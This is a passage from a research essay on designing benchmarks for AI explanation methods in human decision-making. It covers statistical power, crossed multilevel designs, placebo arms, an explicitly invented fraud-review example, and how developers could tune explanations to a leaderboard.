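| | Fraud | X-rays | Average gain | Average normalised gain |
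|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 points | 0 points | 2.0 points | 17% |
| Similar examples | 1 point | 2 points | 1.5 points | 38% |

The heatmap scores higher on average points, and the similar examples score higher on average share. A benchmark's organisers would have to choose between these measures before seeing the data. Average points suit someone who wants the most additional correct decisions from equal numbers of cases in each domain, while average share suits someone who wants to know how much of the available value a method delivers in each. Neither measure accounts for the stakes, and a point on X-rays may matter far more than a point on fraud.

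Normalised gains are also unstable when there is little room for improvement. If two domains each show a gain of 3 points, give or take 2, that gain is 8% to 42% of the possible improvement in a domain with 12 points of room, but 33% to 167% in a domain with only 3. An unweighted average would count both domains equally, even though the second estimate is noisier. Some normalised gains may also be negative or above 100%.

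The choice of baseline can matter even more. For Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, Guo, Wu and colleagues' baseline is the AI's own score of 87%, which leaves at most 13 points for improvement. The 10-point gain from heatmaps would therefore be at least 77% of the possible improvement, although participants with heatmaps scored far below the AI. With the 50% baseline in the later paper by Guo and colleagues, the same gain is about 20% of the possible improvement. Normalised gains can be compared only if they use the same baseline, and readers also need the raw scores to see whether people reached it.

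### How many people and how many domains

A good unit doesn't help if the experiment is too small. In a simple design with two equal groups, the number of people required is approximately:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from a statistical power of 80%, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

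| Standardised effect | Where it comes from | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Haag's high-risk studies | 200 |
| 0.09 | Haag's overall average | 1,940 |
| 0.05 | Haag's low-risk studies | 6,280 |
| 0.04 | Feature attribution compared with similar examples | 9,810 |

With about 100 people per group, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.40 or more. Most published experiments on explanations are therefore too small to detect an average-sized benefit, and those that report a significant effect have probably overestimated it. The last row is the most relevant to a ranking, because two methods that both help will usually differ less from each other than from AI-only support. Ranking them therefore takes more people than showing that they work. Researchers can reduce the number of people needed by having each person work both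 with and without the explanation, but then practice and habits carry over.

To generalise to other domains, a benchmark needs enough domains as well as enough participants. If the true effects vary between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2, a benchmark that measures the effect perfectly in each of five domains still has a standard error of 0.2/√5, or 0.09, for the average. That is as large as the average effect, and the standard error would be larger with a limited number of participants. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.09, the benchmark would need about 39 domains. Eight would be enough if the standard deviation is 0.09, as Haag's data suggest when the five extreme results are excluded.

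Five domains also give a poor estimate of how much the effects vary. If the effects in those five have a standard deviation of 0.2, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.12 to 0.57, so researchers would not know whether they needed eight domains, 39 or many more.

These calculations treat the domains as a random sample of all the decisions the results should apply to, but researchers choose domains that have public data, clear answers and willing participants. A benchmark of 39 such domains would give a precise average for decisions of that kind, but not necessarily for child protection, where the right answer is often unknown.

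### Which rankings the data could support

In the pooled data, people classify cases more accurately with explained advice than with no support. Explained advice also appears slightly better on average than advice alone, though this result depends partly on studies with a high risk of bias. The data do not support any general ranking of feature attribution, similar examples and counterfactuals.

A single experiment can support a narrower ranking if it randomly assigns people to different explanations of the same advice on the same cases. Buçinca and colleagues did something close to this and found that people caught more of the AI's errors when shown similar plates of food than when shown lists of ingredients. The ranking covers only those two displays, for one task and one simulated AI.

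To find out whether such a ranking holds elsewhere, researchers need a crossed design, which tests every method in every domain. Each domain has its own group with AI-only support and uses the same cases, advice and participant pool for every method. An easy domain then helps every method equally, so it can't create a false difference like the one between heatmaps and counterfactuals above.

A crossed design can also make the comparison more precise. Suppose the effect of each method varies between domains with a standard deviation of 0.2. If researchers test one method in five domains and another in five different domains, the difference between their averages has a standard error of at least 0.13. If they test both methods in the same five domains, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8 across domains, this minimum falls to 0.06. If the correlation is zero, the minimum stays at 0.13.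 In that case the methods suit different domains, and knowing which is better overall would be of little help in choosing one for a particular job.

A multilevel model can separate these possibilities. For a crossed design, it describes each result as a sum:

Gain over AI-only support = overall average + method + domain + method-by-domain interaction + sampling error

The method term shows how much better or worse a method is than the others across all domains. The domain term shows how much explanations of any kind help in that domain. The interaction term shows how much better or worse a method does in a particular domain than the other two terms predict. If the interaction is large compared with the differences between methods, no general ranking of methods exists. Vaccaro and colleagues used a multilevel model that separated variation within experiments from variation between them. But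 a model can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the domain if the experiments seldom test the same methods in more than one domain.

Multilevel models also pull striking results from small experiments toward the average. Suppose an experiment with 100 people in each group finds that a heatmap has an effect of 0.40 in one domain, with a standard error of 0.14. If effects average 0.09 across domains, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the best estimate for this domain is about 0.30, because a result so far above the average is probably partly luck.

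The same model should treat both the people and the cases as samples. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow when everyone has judged the same few AI errors, as the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study did.

Such models require a record of every decision, which few researchers publish. Berger and colleagues could use only three studies to examine how people learned from case to case. Vaccaro and colleagues call for a shared repository of raw data and for common tasks, incentives and measures, so that later experiments can fill the gaps in earlier ones.

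Even a crossed benchmark with five domains could be a poor guide to a method's effect in a sixth. If true effects average 0.09 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the method could plausibly have an effect of −0.3 or 0.5 in the new domain. A good record in other domains would be a reason to test that method first, but an organisation would still need its own comparison with AI-only support before relying on it.

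## A specification for a benchmark

Researchers can combine results on fraud and on X-rays in one statistical model only if studies in both domains follow the same rules, including the same measures and the same arms (the versions of the screen that an experiment compares). Several groups have already built or proposed parts of such a benchmark.

### Existing attempts

The most complete is OpenHEXAI, free software described by Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *OpenHEXAI*. It extends OpenXAI, which scores explanations without people. It offers seven datasets from finance, criminal justice and education, two trained models for each, six feature-attribution methods, a ready-made website for participants, and scripts that calculate accuracy, time, reliance and fairness. An "evaluation card" prompts researchers to record details that papers often omit, such as why they excluded participants.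 (*WebXAII* (2025) presents another open-source web framework for such studies.)

Ma and colleagues had a budget of $2,000 and tested the software on 371 crowd workers. Each worker made 20 decisions, either about loan applicants or about whether convicted criminals would reoffend after release. About 30 workers used each version of the screen.

| Correct decisions | Loan applicants | Reoffending |
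|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| AI-only support | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| AI with LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| AI with SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| AI with SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| AI with Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| AI alone | 67.5% | 59.5% |

SHAP appears to add 13 points to the advice on loans and less than 3 on reoffending. But the experiment had no placebo and no group that knew the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether the content of the SHAP charts made the difference. The loan model was also a poor choice. Its published accuracy and F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) together imply that it did not correctly identify any bad risks, so approving everyone would have been at least as accurate.

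Researchers also met in 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, to design reusable experiments on explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, the meeting's report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, defines criteria such as understanding, trust and reliance, and sketches several studies. In one, nurses choose which of ten patients should get the only free intensive-care bed, then choose again after seeing an AI's ranking that is right 80% of the time. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees a counterfactual, and a third also sees a feature attribution.

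This is a sound basic design with a proper control for the advice. It lacks a placebo, payoffs and a sample size, and it leaves open how to determine which patient was the right choice. The participants who sketched another study, on tumour images, had not settled whether to tell doctors the AI's real accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95%. A benchmark has to give the real accuracy, because people can't rely on advice appropriately if the experimenter has misinformed them about how accurate it is.

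A third proposal comes from Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, who want researchers to test people and AI together in "centaur evaluations". According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, such an evaluation specifies who takes part, what the person and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. The lab writes the joint performance as

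Y = f(K, L)

where K is the AI's computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting L to zero gives the score of the AI alone, and setting K to zero gives the score of the person alone.

The proposal is meant for comparing AI models. To compare explanations, researchers would keep the model fixed and change only what the screen shows. The time budget would still be useful, because an explanation that helps an analyst who has two minutes may only delay one who has 20 seconds. But the proposal has no placebo, and the lab describes its own evaluations as still "being prepared".

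### Requirements

A benchmark that could rank explanation methods fairly would have to meet eight requirements:

1. A written decision problem, with a payoff for every combination of action and true state, because otherwise nobody can say how many false alarms are worth one missed fraud.
2. Proof before the study that explanations could help, because no method can show its value on a task without room for improvement. Guo and colleagues suggest a pilot without explanations, which shows what information people fail to use. Researchers can then choose explanations that supply it.
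3. Tasks sampled from several domains and scored for complexity, because a method may suit one kind of task and not another.
4. A known AI error rate, broken down by type of error, because an explanation can help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong.
5. Participants who match the intended users, because knowledge and habits affect how people use an explanation.
6. Fixed outcome measures, because researchers otherwise choose different ones.
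7. Preregistration, because 30 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold will produce one or two false findings on average even if no explanation has any effect.
8. Open data on every single decision, because averages don't allow others to separate the effects of people, cases and methods.

The sixth requirement matters even when measures share a name. Ma and colleagues report over-reliance of 20% for SHAP on the loan task, which is the number of wrong recommendations people accepted divided by the total number of decisions. Most researchers divide by the number of wrong recommendations instead, which gives about 61%. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) includes one study that measured how often people followed the advice, another that measured how often they changed their decision, and a third that measured the average gap between their answer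 and the AI's. At Dagstuhl, Timo Speith reported finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications.

### The arms

Each domain needs people working alone, people with AI-only support, people who also know the AI's accuracy, people with a placebo, and people with each explanation method. The score of the AI alone requires no participants. Each pair of arms answers a different question:

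| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| AI-only support and person alone | Does the advice help? |
| Explanation and AI-only support | Does the explanation add anything to the advice? |
| Explanation and placebo | Does its content matter, or only the presence of extra material? |
| Explanation and stated accuracy | Does it do more than a sentence about the AI's record? |
| Explanation and the better of person alone and AI alone | Do people with the explanation achieve complementary performance? |
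| One explanation and another | Which method is better for this task? |

The placebo must look like the explanation it stands in for, so methods with different formats need different placebos. Randomly shaded words are a fair placebo for a heatmap, as in Lai and Tan's experiment, but not for a set of similar past cases.

### A recent model for the design

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) meets several of these requirements. Its 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews across five datasets, one of which contained real card payments. The reviewers saw either no explanation or one of eight variants of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in a missing feature. Every variant used the same bar chart format, so any difference between them had to come from the content of the explanations. The researchers also published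 the individual reviews.

No variant measurably improved accuracy, but three raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Scores calculated without people did not help in choosing a variant. Explanations that concentrated on fewer features, which many researchers assume are easier to use, were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias in these results, but they do not report how often participants accepted wrong advice, and people can feel more confident without accepting more of it.

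The accuracy result is also imprecise, because the researchers spread the reviews over nine conditions. For a typical variant, the 95% interval for the odds of a correct decision runs from about 30% lower to 50% higher than with no explanation. If people were right 75% of the time without an explanation, they could be right from 68% to 82% of the time with one. A benchmark needs fewer conditions or many more reviews.

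### Fraud review: cases and payoffs

Suppose a merchant wants to test two kinds of explanation for its fraud analysts: a SHAP list and three similar past orders with their outcomes. All figures below are invented unless they come from a named study.

The cases must be orders whose outcome the merchant knows, which rules out orders it declined. The merchant therefore approves 1,000 randomly chosen orders from the review band without checking them, and waits several months for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent ones. It samples only orders of $80 to $120, so that a few large orders can't dominate the result. The payoffs for a $100 order are as follows.

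| Action | Genuine order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | $0 | −$300 |
| Decline | −$80 | $0 |
| Escalate | −$50 | −$50 |

The losses of $80 and $300 come from Amarasinghe and colleagues. The cost of escalation has to reflect how scarce senior staff's time is. Ten minutes might cost $10 in wages, but at that price an ideal agent would escalate every order with a fraud risk between 3% and 88%, far more than senior staff could handle. At $50, the ideal agent approves orders below a risk of 17%, declines those above 38% and escalates the rest.

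Of the 1,000 orders, 150 turn out to be fraudulent. Approving every order to find out which were fraudulent has cost the merchant $45,000, about $16,000 more than its analysts would normally have lost on these orders.

The AI recommends declining 150 of the orders, of which 75 are fraudulent, and approving 850, of which 75 are fraudulent. It is wrong on 150 orders, half of them missed frauds and half false alarms. Following it every time would lose an average of $28.50 an order, and an ideal agent who saw only the advice could do no better.

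Next, the researchers estimate how well an ideal agent could do using all the information on the screen. Suppose that agent would lose $18.50 an order. Better explanations could then reduce losses by at most $10 an order. If the possible reduction were only $1, the researchers should stop here or look for another task.

### Fraud review: protocol

Fifty analysts from several merchants each review 420 orders in seven blocks of 60. They see the AI's advice from the start, as they do at work. Before they begin, they learn the payoffs and that 15% of the orders are fraudulent. Their bonus shrinks as their losses grow. They get no feedback until the end, since it would reveal the AI's accuracy.

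Six of the blocks come in random sequence: no AI, AI-only support, the SHAP list, a list of random features, similar past orders, and randomly chosen past orders. The two lists of past orders look the same on the screen. Every order appears in every arm, but no analyst sees the same order twice.

Stated accuracy has to come last because analysts can't forget it once they've read it. In the seventh block, a randomly chosen half of the analysts read that about 50% of the orders the AI flags are fraudulent, as are about one in 11 of the orders it clears. Telling them only that the AI is "85% accurate" would be less useful, because approving every order would also be 85% accurate. The other analysts repeat AI-only support, which shows how much analysts improve or tire by that point. The stated-accuracy result is the least precise because it comes from half as many reviews.

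The experiment produces 21,000 reviews. At about a minute each, that is seven hours per analyst and 350 hours in total.

### Fraud review: sample and analysis

The researchers fit a multilevel model in which both analysts and orders are samples from larger groups. For the comparison between two full arms, the uncertainty has three parts:

Variance of the difference = A²/analysts + O²/orders + 2R²/reviews per arm

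A is how much the explanation's effect varies from analyst to analyst, O is how much it varies from order to order, and R is the remaining noise in a single review. These figures would have to come from a pilot, but suppose A is $4, O is $10 and R is $45. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the smallest difference the experiment would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors.

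| Analysts | Orders per analyst in each arm | Reviews per arm | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 140 | 420 | $10.90 |
| 50 | 60 | 3,000 | $3.70 |
| 50 | 120 | 6,000 | $2.90 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,000 | $2.70 |

The experiment could miss a method that captured the entire $10 available if it had only three analysts, but with 50 it would reliably detect one that captured about 40%. The researchers name two main comparisons in advance, which test each explanation against AI-only support. Allowing for two tests instead of one raises the smallest difference the experiment can reliably detect from $3.70 to about $4.10.

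### Fraud review: the published results

The benchmark would then publish a table like this one, with the payoffs and all 21,000 decisions. Loss is per order, and lower is better.

| Arm | Loss | Difference from AI-only support (95% interval) | Frauds approved | Genuine orders declined | Escalated | Wrong advice accepted | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $35.00 | +$6.20 (3.60 to 8.80) | 54% | 12% | 5% | – | 79 |
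| AI alone | $28.50 | – | 50% | 9% | – | – | – |
| AI-only support | $28.80 | – | 47% | 9% | 3% | 78% | 51 |
| Stated accuracy | $28.10 | −$0.70 (−4.30 to 2.90) | 44% | 10% | 3% | 79% | 52 |
| Random features | $27.90 | −$0.90 (−3.50 to 1.70) | 45% | 9% | 3% | 77% | 60 |
| SHAP list | $27.40 | −$1.40 (−4.00 to 1.20) | 44% | 9% | 3% | 76% | 66 |
| Random past orders | $28.30 | −$0.50 (−3.10 to 2.10) | 46% | 9% | 3% | 77% | 64 |
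| Similar past orders | $24.30 | −$4.50 (−7.10 to −1.90) | 36% | 9% | 4% | 65% | 72 |

In this invented example, similar past orders save $4.50 an order compared with AI-only support, or 45% of the available $10. They save $4.00 more than their placebo, so their content matters. They take 21 seconds longer to use, which costs about 35 cents at $60 an hour. The SHAP list is only 50 cents better than random features, and the data can't show whether it helps. The $3.10 gap between the two methods, with an interval from 50 cents to $5.70, would justify ranking similar past orders first for this task.

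Analysts shown similar past orders also lose less than the AI alone. To claim complementary performance, the researchers would need a separate interval for that comparison, because the result also depends on how skilled these 50 analysts happen to be.

### What repeated decisions and screening can save

Repeated decisions reduce the number of participants needed, because each analyst contributes hundreds of reviews and her decisions in one arm serve as the comparison for her decisions in another. Using the same orders in every arm also makes smaller differences detectable. The loss on a single order has a standard deviation of about $78, mostly because some orders are fraudulent and hard to spot. If two thirds of the variance lies between orders, it cancels out when both arms contain the same ones, leaving the standard deviation of $45 used in the calculation. With a different set of 3,000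 orders for each arm, the smallest detectable difference would be $5.90 instead of $3.70.

More reviews cannot remove the variation between analysts. With three analysts, the smallest detectable difference would still be about $6.50 even if they reviewed an unlimited number of orders. More reviews also cannot make up for having too few AI errors or domains.

Screening methods in advance saves more. Each method in the fraud experiment needs 3,000 reviews, and another 3,000 if it needs its own placebo, so rejecting eight out of ten candidates could save up to 48,000 reviews, or 800 hours of analysts' time. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a similar order for medical heatmaps, checking their consistency, plausibility and fidelity first and testing their usefulness with people only if they pass. Filtering by plausibility is risky, though, because a heatmap that looks odd may accurately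 reflect a faulty model.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* a middle stage in which AI models trained on human behaviour replace participants. They would use it only for screening, because such models probably show less bias, fatigue and variety than real users.

Choosing tasks carefully can reduce the number of participants needed even more than choosing methods. Ma and colleagues calculated from their own results that repeating their experiment would need 154 people on the loan task and 22,395 on the reoffending task. These numbers are rough because they treat differences between groups of about 30 people as the true effects. If the SHAP group did well partly by luck, 154 is too few. A safer method is to choose the smallest gain that would justify the expense and calculate the sample size from that.

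Screening can't make the surviving methods easier to tell apart, because it tends to keep the good ones, and two good methods may differ by less than a dollar per order.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

The merchant eventually learns which orders were fraudulent, but a child-protection agency may never learn whether it should have investigated a family.

A panel of experts' judgments can substitute for a known correct answer. The experts should judge each case separately and without seeing the AI's advice, since they might otherwise repeat it. If four out of five would investigate, "investigate" can score 0.8 and "don't investigate" 0.2, so participants lose little on cases that divide the experts. The benchmark then measures whether explanations bring people closer to expert opinion, which may itself be wrong. Where people rank several options, as in the intensive-care example,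 Stumpf and colleagues also suggest measuring the chosen patient's position in the correct ranking. Choosing the second most urgent patient is a smaller mistake than choosing the tenth.

Later outcomes are better evidence when an organisation records them regardless of the decision, as hospitals in the Colorado trial did with children's injuries. But they take months or years to arrive and cover only part of what matters. An unnecessary investigation can also harm a family, and hospital records would not show that harm.

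Researchers can also measure how people reach a decision, for example whether they open the record that contradicts the advice. One way is to plant faults like the one in Allegheny County. The researchers take a stored report, replace the family's history with a zero and let the model recalculate the score. They don't know what should happen to the family, but they know the score is wrong, so they can count how many workers notice the error with each explanation. This tests whether people detect faulty inputs, but not whether they would make better decisions when the inputs are correct.

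### The cost of professionals' time

At $60 an hour, the 350 hours in the fraud design would cost $21,000 in wages, and a similar experiment with doctors would cost several times as much. Kulveit and colleagues propose sharing the cost through common platforms and using real participants only for systems close to deployment. They note that companies already recruit patients for clinical trials on contract, and that a similar service could recruit analysts or nurses.

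Lay participants could do some of the early work if they respond to explanations as professionals do. In the data from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, professional analysts were typically about 12% faster than other participants, with no measurable difference in accuracy. This is weak support for using substitutes, because there were only five professionals, four of the five datasets had nothing to do with fraud, and the published analysis doesn't test whether explanations affected the two groups differently. A benchmark could answer the question for each domain by giving both groups the same cases once. If the methods rank in the same order for both groups, later rounds could use lay participants for screening and professionals for the final comparison.

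An employer may also agree to lend its staff if the sessions double as training. After the last block, the researchers could show each analyst which frauds she missed.

### Explanations tuned to the test

Once a benchmark has a leaderboard, developers will adjust their methods to score well on it. Some of these adjustments will be improvements, such as changing an explanation so that analysts lose less money on orders they have never seen.

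A method can exploit the particular cases in a benchmark or the way it is scored. To prevent methods from being tuned to the cases, developers should submit their software before the organisers draw them, and each round should use new ones. The organisers can publish the old cases for practice. To make the scoring harder to exploit, they should rank methods by the payoffs and not by users' confidence or satisfaction, which a persuasive display can raise without improving decisions. Reporting results separately for cases where the advice is wrong also exposes a method that gains only by making people follow advice more often.

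A subtler trick is to hide a second prediction in the explanation. Suppose a developer trains a more accurate fraud model and uses it to choose which "reasons" to display, showing alarming ones only when the better model predicts fraud. Analysts would improve, but only because the explanation gave them a better prediction. The organisers can check for this by training an algorithm on the AI's recommendation and the explanation together. If the algorithm predicts fraud much better than the recommendation alone, the explanation contains extra evidence about the outcome. This may be legitimate, for example when the explanation openly shows similar past orders and their outcomes. The fair comparison is then with an AI-only arm whose recommendation uses the same evidence.

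### Models that change before the study ends

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how access to language models affects human performance. The interviewees described models that changed mid-study, so that early and late participants used different systems. The solutions they reported include keeping a fixed, numbered version of the model for the whole study and creating a shared library of standard tasks, which would make results from successive models easier to compare.

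The fraud design avoids the first problem because the researchers can store the advice and explanations for all 1,000 orders in advance. Storing them doesn't work if users can ask questions. Researchers would then need a model they can run themselves, or a supplier's promise to keep the old version available.

Even if an experiment is stable, the model it tested may no longer be in use. Separate results for right and wrong advice can be used to estimate the effect of a new error rate. In the example, analysts accept 78% of the wrong advice with AI-only support and 65% with similar past orders. Showing past orders therefore prevents about 20 mistakes per 1,000 orders if the model makes 150 errors, but only six or seven if it makes 50. This estimate assumes that analysts would accept the new model's wrong advice at the same rates, which is doubtful if the remaining errors are harder to spot.

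The benchmark therefore needs to be renewed regularly. Each year, the organisers could collect new orders, since fraudsters change their methods too, and run a small experiment with the current model. The experiment would need just three conditions: AI-only support, the leading explanation and its placebo. If the explanation's advantage persists through several changes of model, buyers have some reason to expect it to persist through the next. The organisers should retire the task when the AI alone scores close to an ideal agent who sees everything on the screen, because explanations can then add almost nothing.

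People change over time, as models do. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they will use it after a few years of practice. A yearly round measures only how well they use it now, but comparing new analysts with experienced ones would give some idea of the effect of practice.

### A version for a small budget

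A group with a few thousand dollars can't rank methods across domains, but it can test one explanation properly. It should run only three arms: AI-only support, a placebo and the explanation itself. It should still keep the payoffs, the known error rate, preregistration and open data, which cost little.

For example, 300 crowd workers in three groups of 100 could each make 40 decisions. If their true accuracy averages 75% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the experiment would reliably detect differences between two groups as small as about 3.3 points. With 30 people per group and 20 decisions each, as in the trial by Ma and colleagues, the smallest such difference is nearly 8 points. At the $9.92 an hour they paid, 20-minute sessions for 300 people would cost about $1,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees. The experiment would show whether the explanation has a fairly large effect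 on lay people doing that task, and whether its content causes that effect.

A company with three analysts can use the same three arms to test only whether an explanation helps those analysts. Because it does not need to generalise to others, it can leave the variation between analysts out of the calculation. With 320 orders per analyst in each arm, the smallest detectable difference then falls from $8.70 to $5.80. The result would not be reliable evidence about analysts elsewhere or anyone the company hires later.

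Groups that can't afford to recruit participants can still calculate how much explanations could improve decisions on a task, or reanalyse published decisions such as the 3,735 reviews from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues. Either could stop a larger group from spending its budget on a task where no explanation could make a detectable difference.
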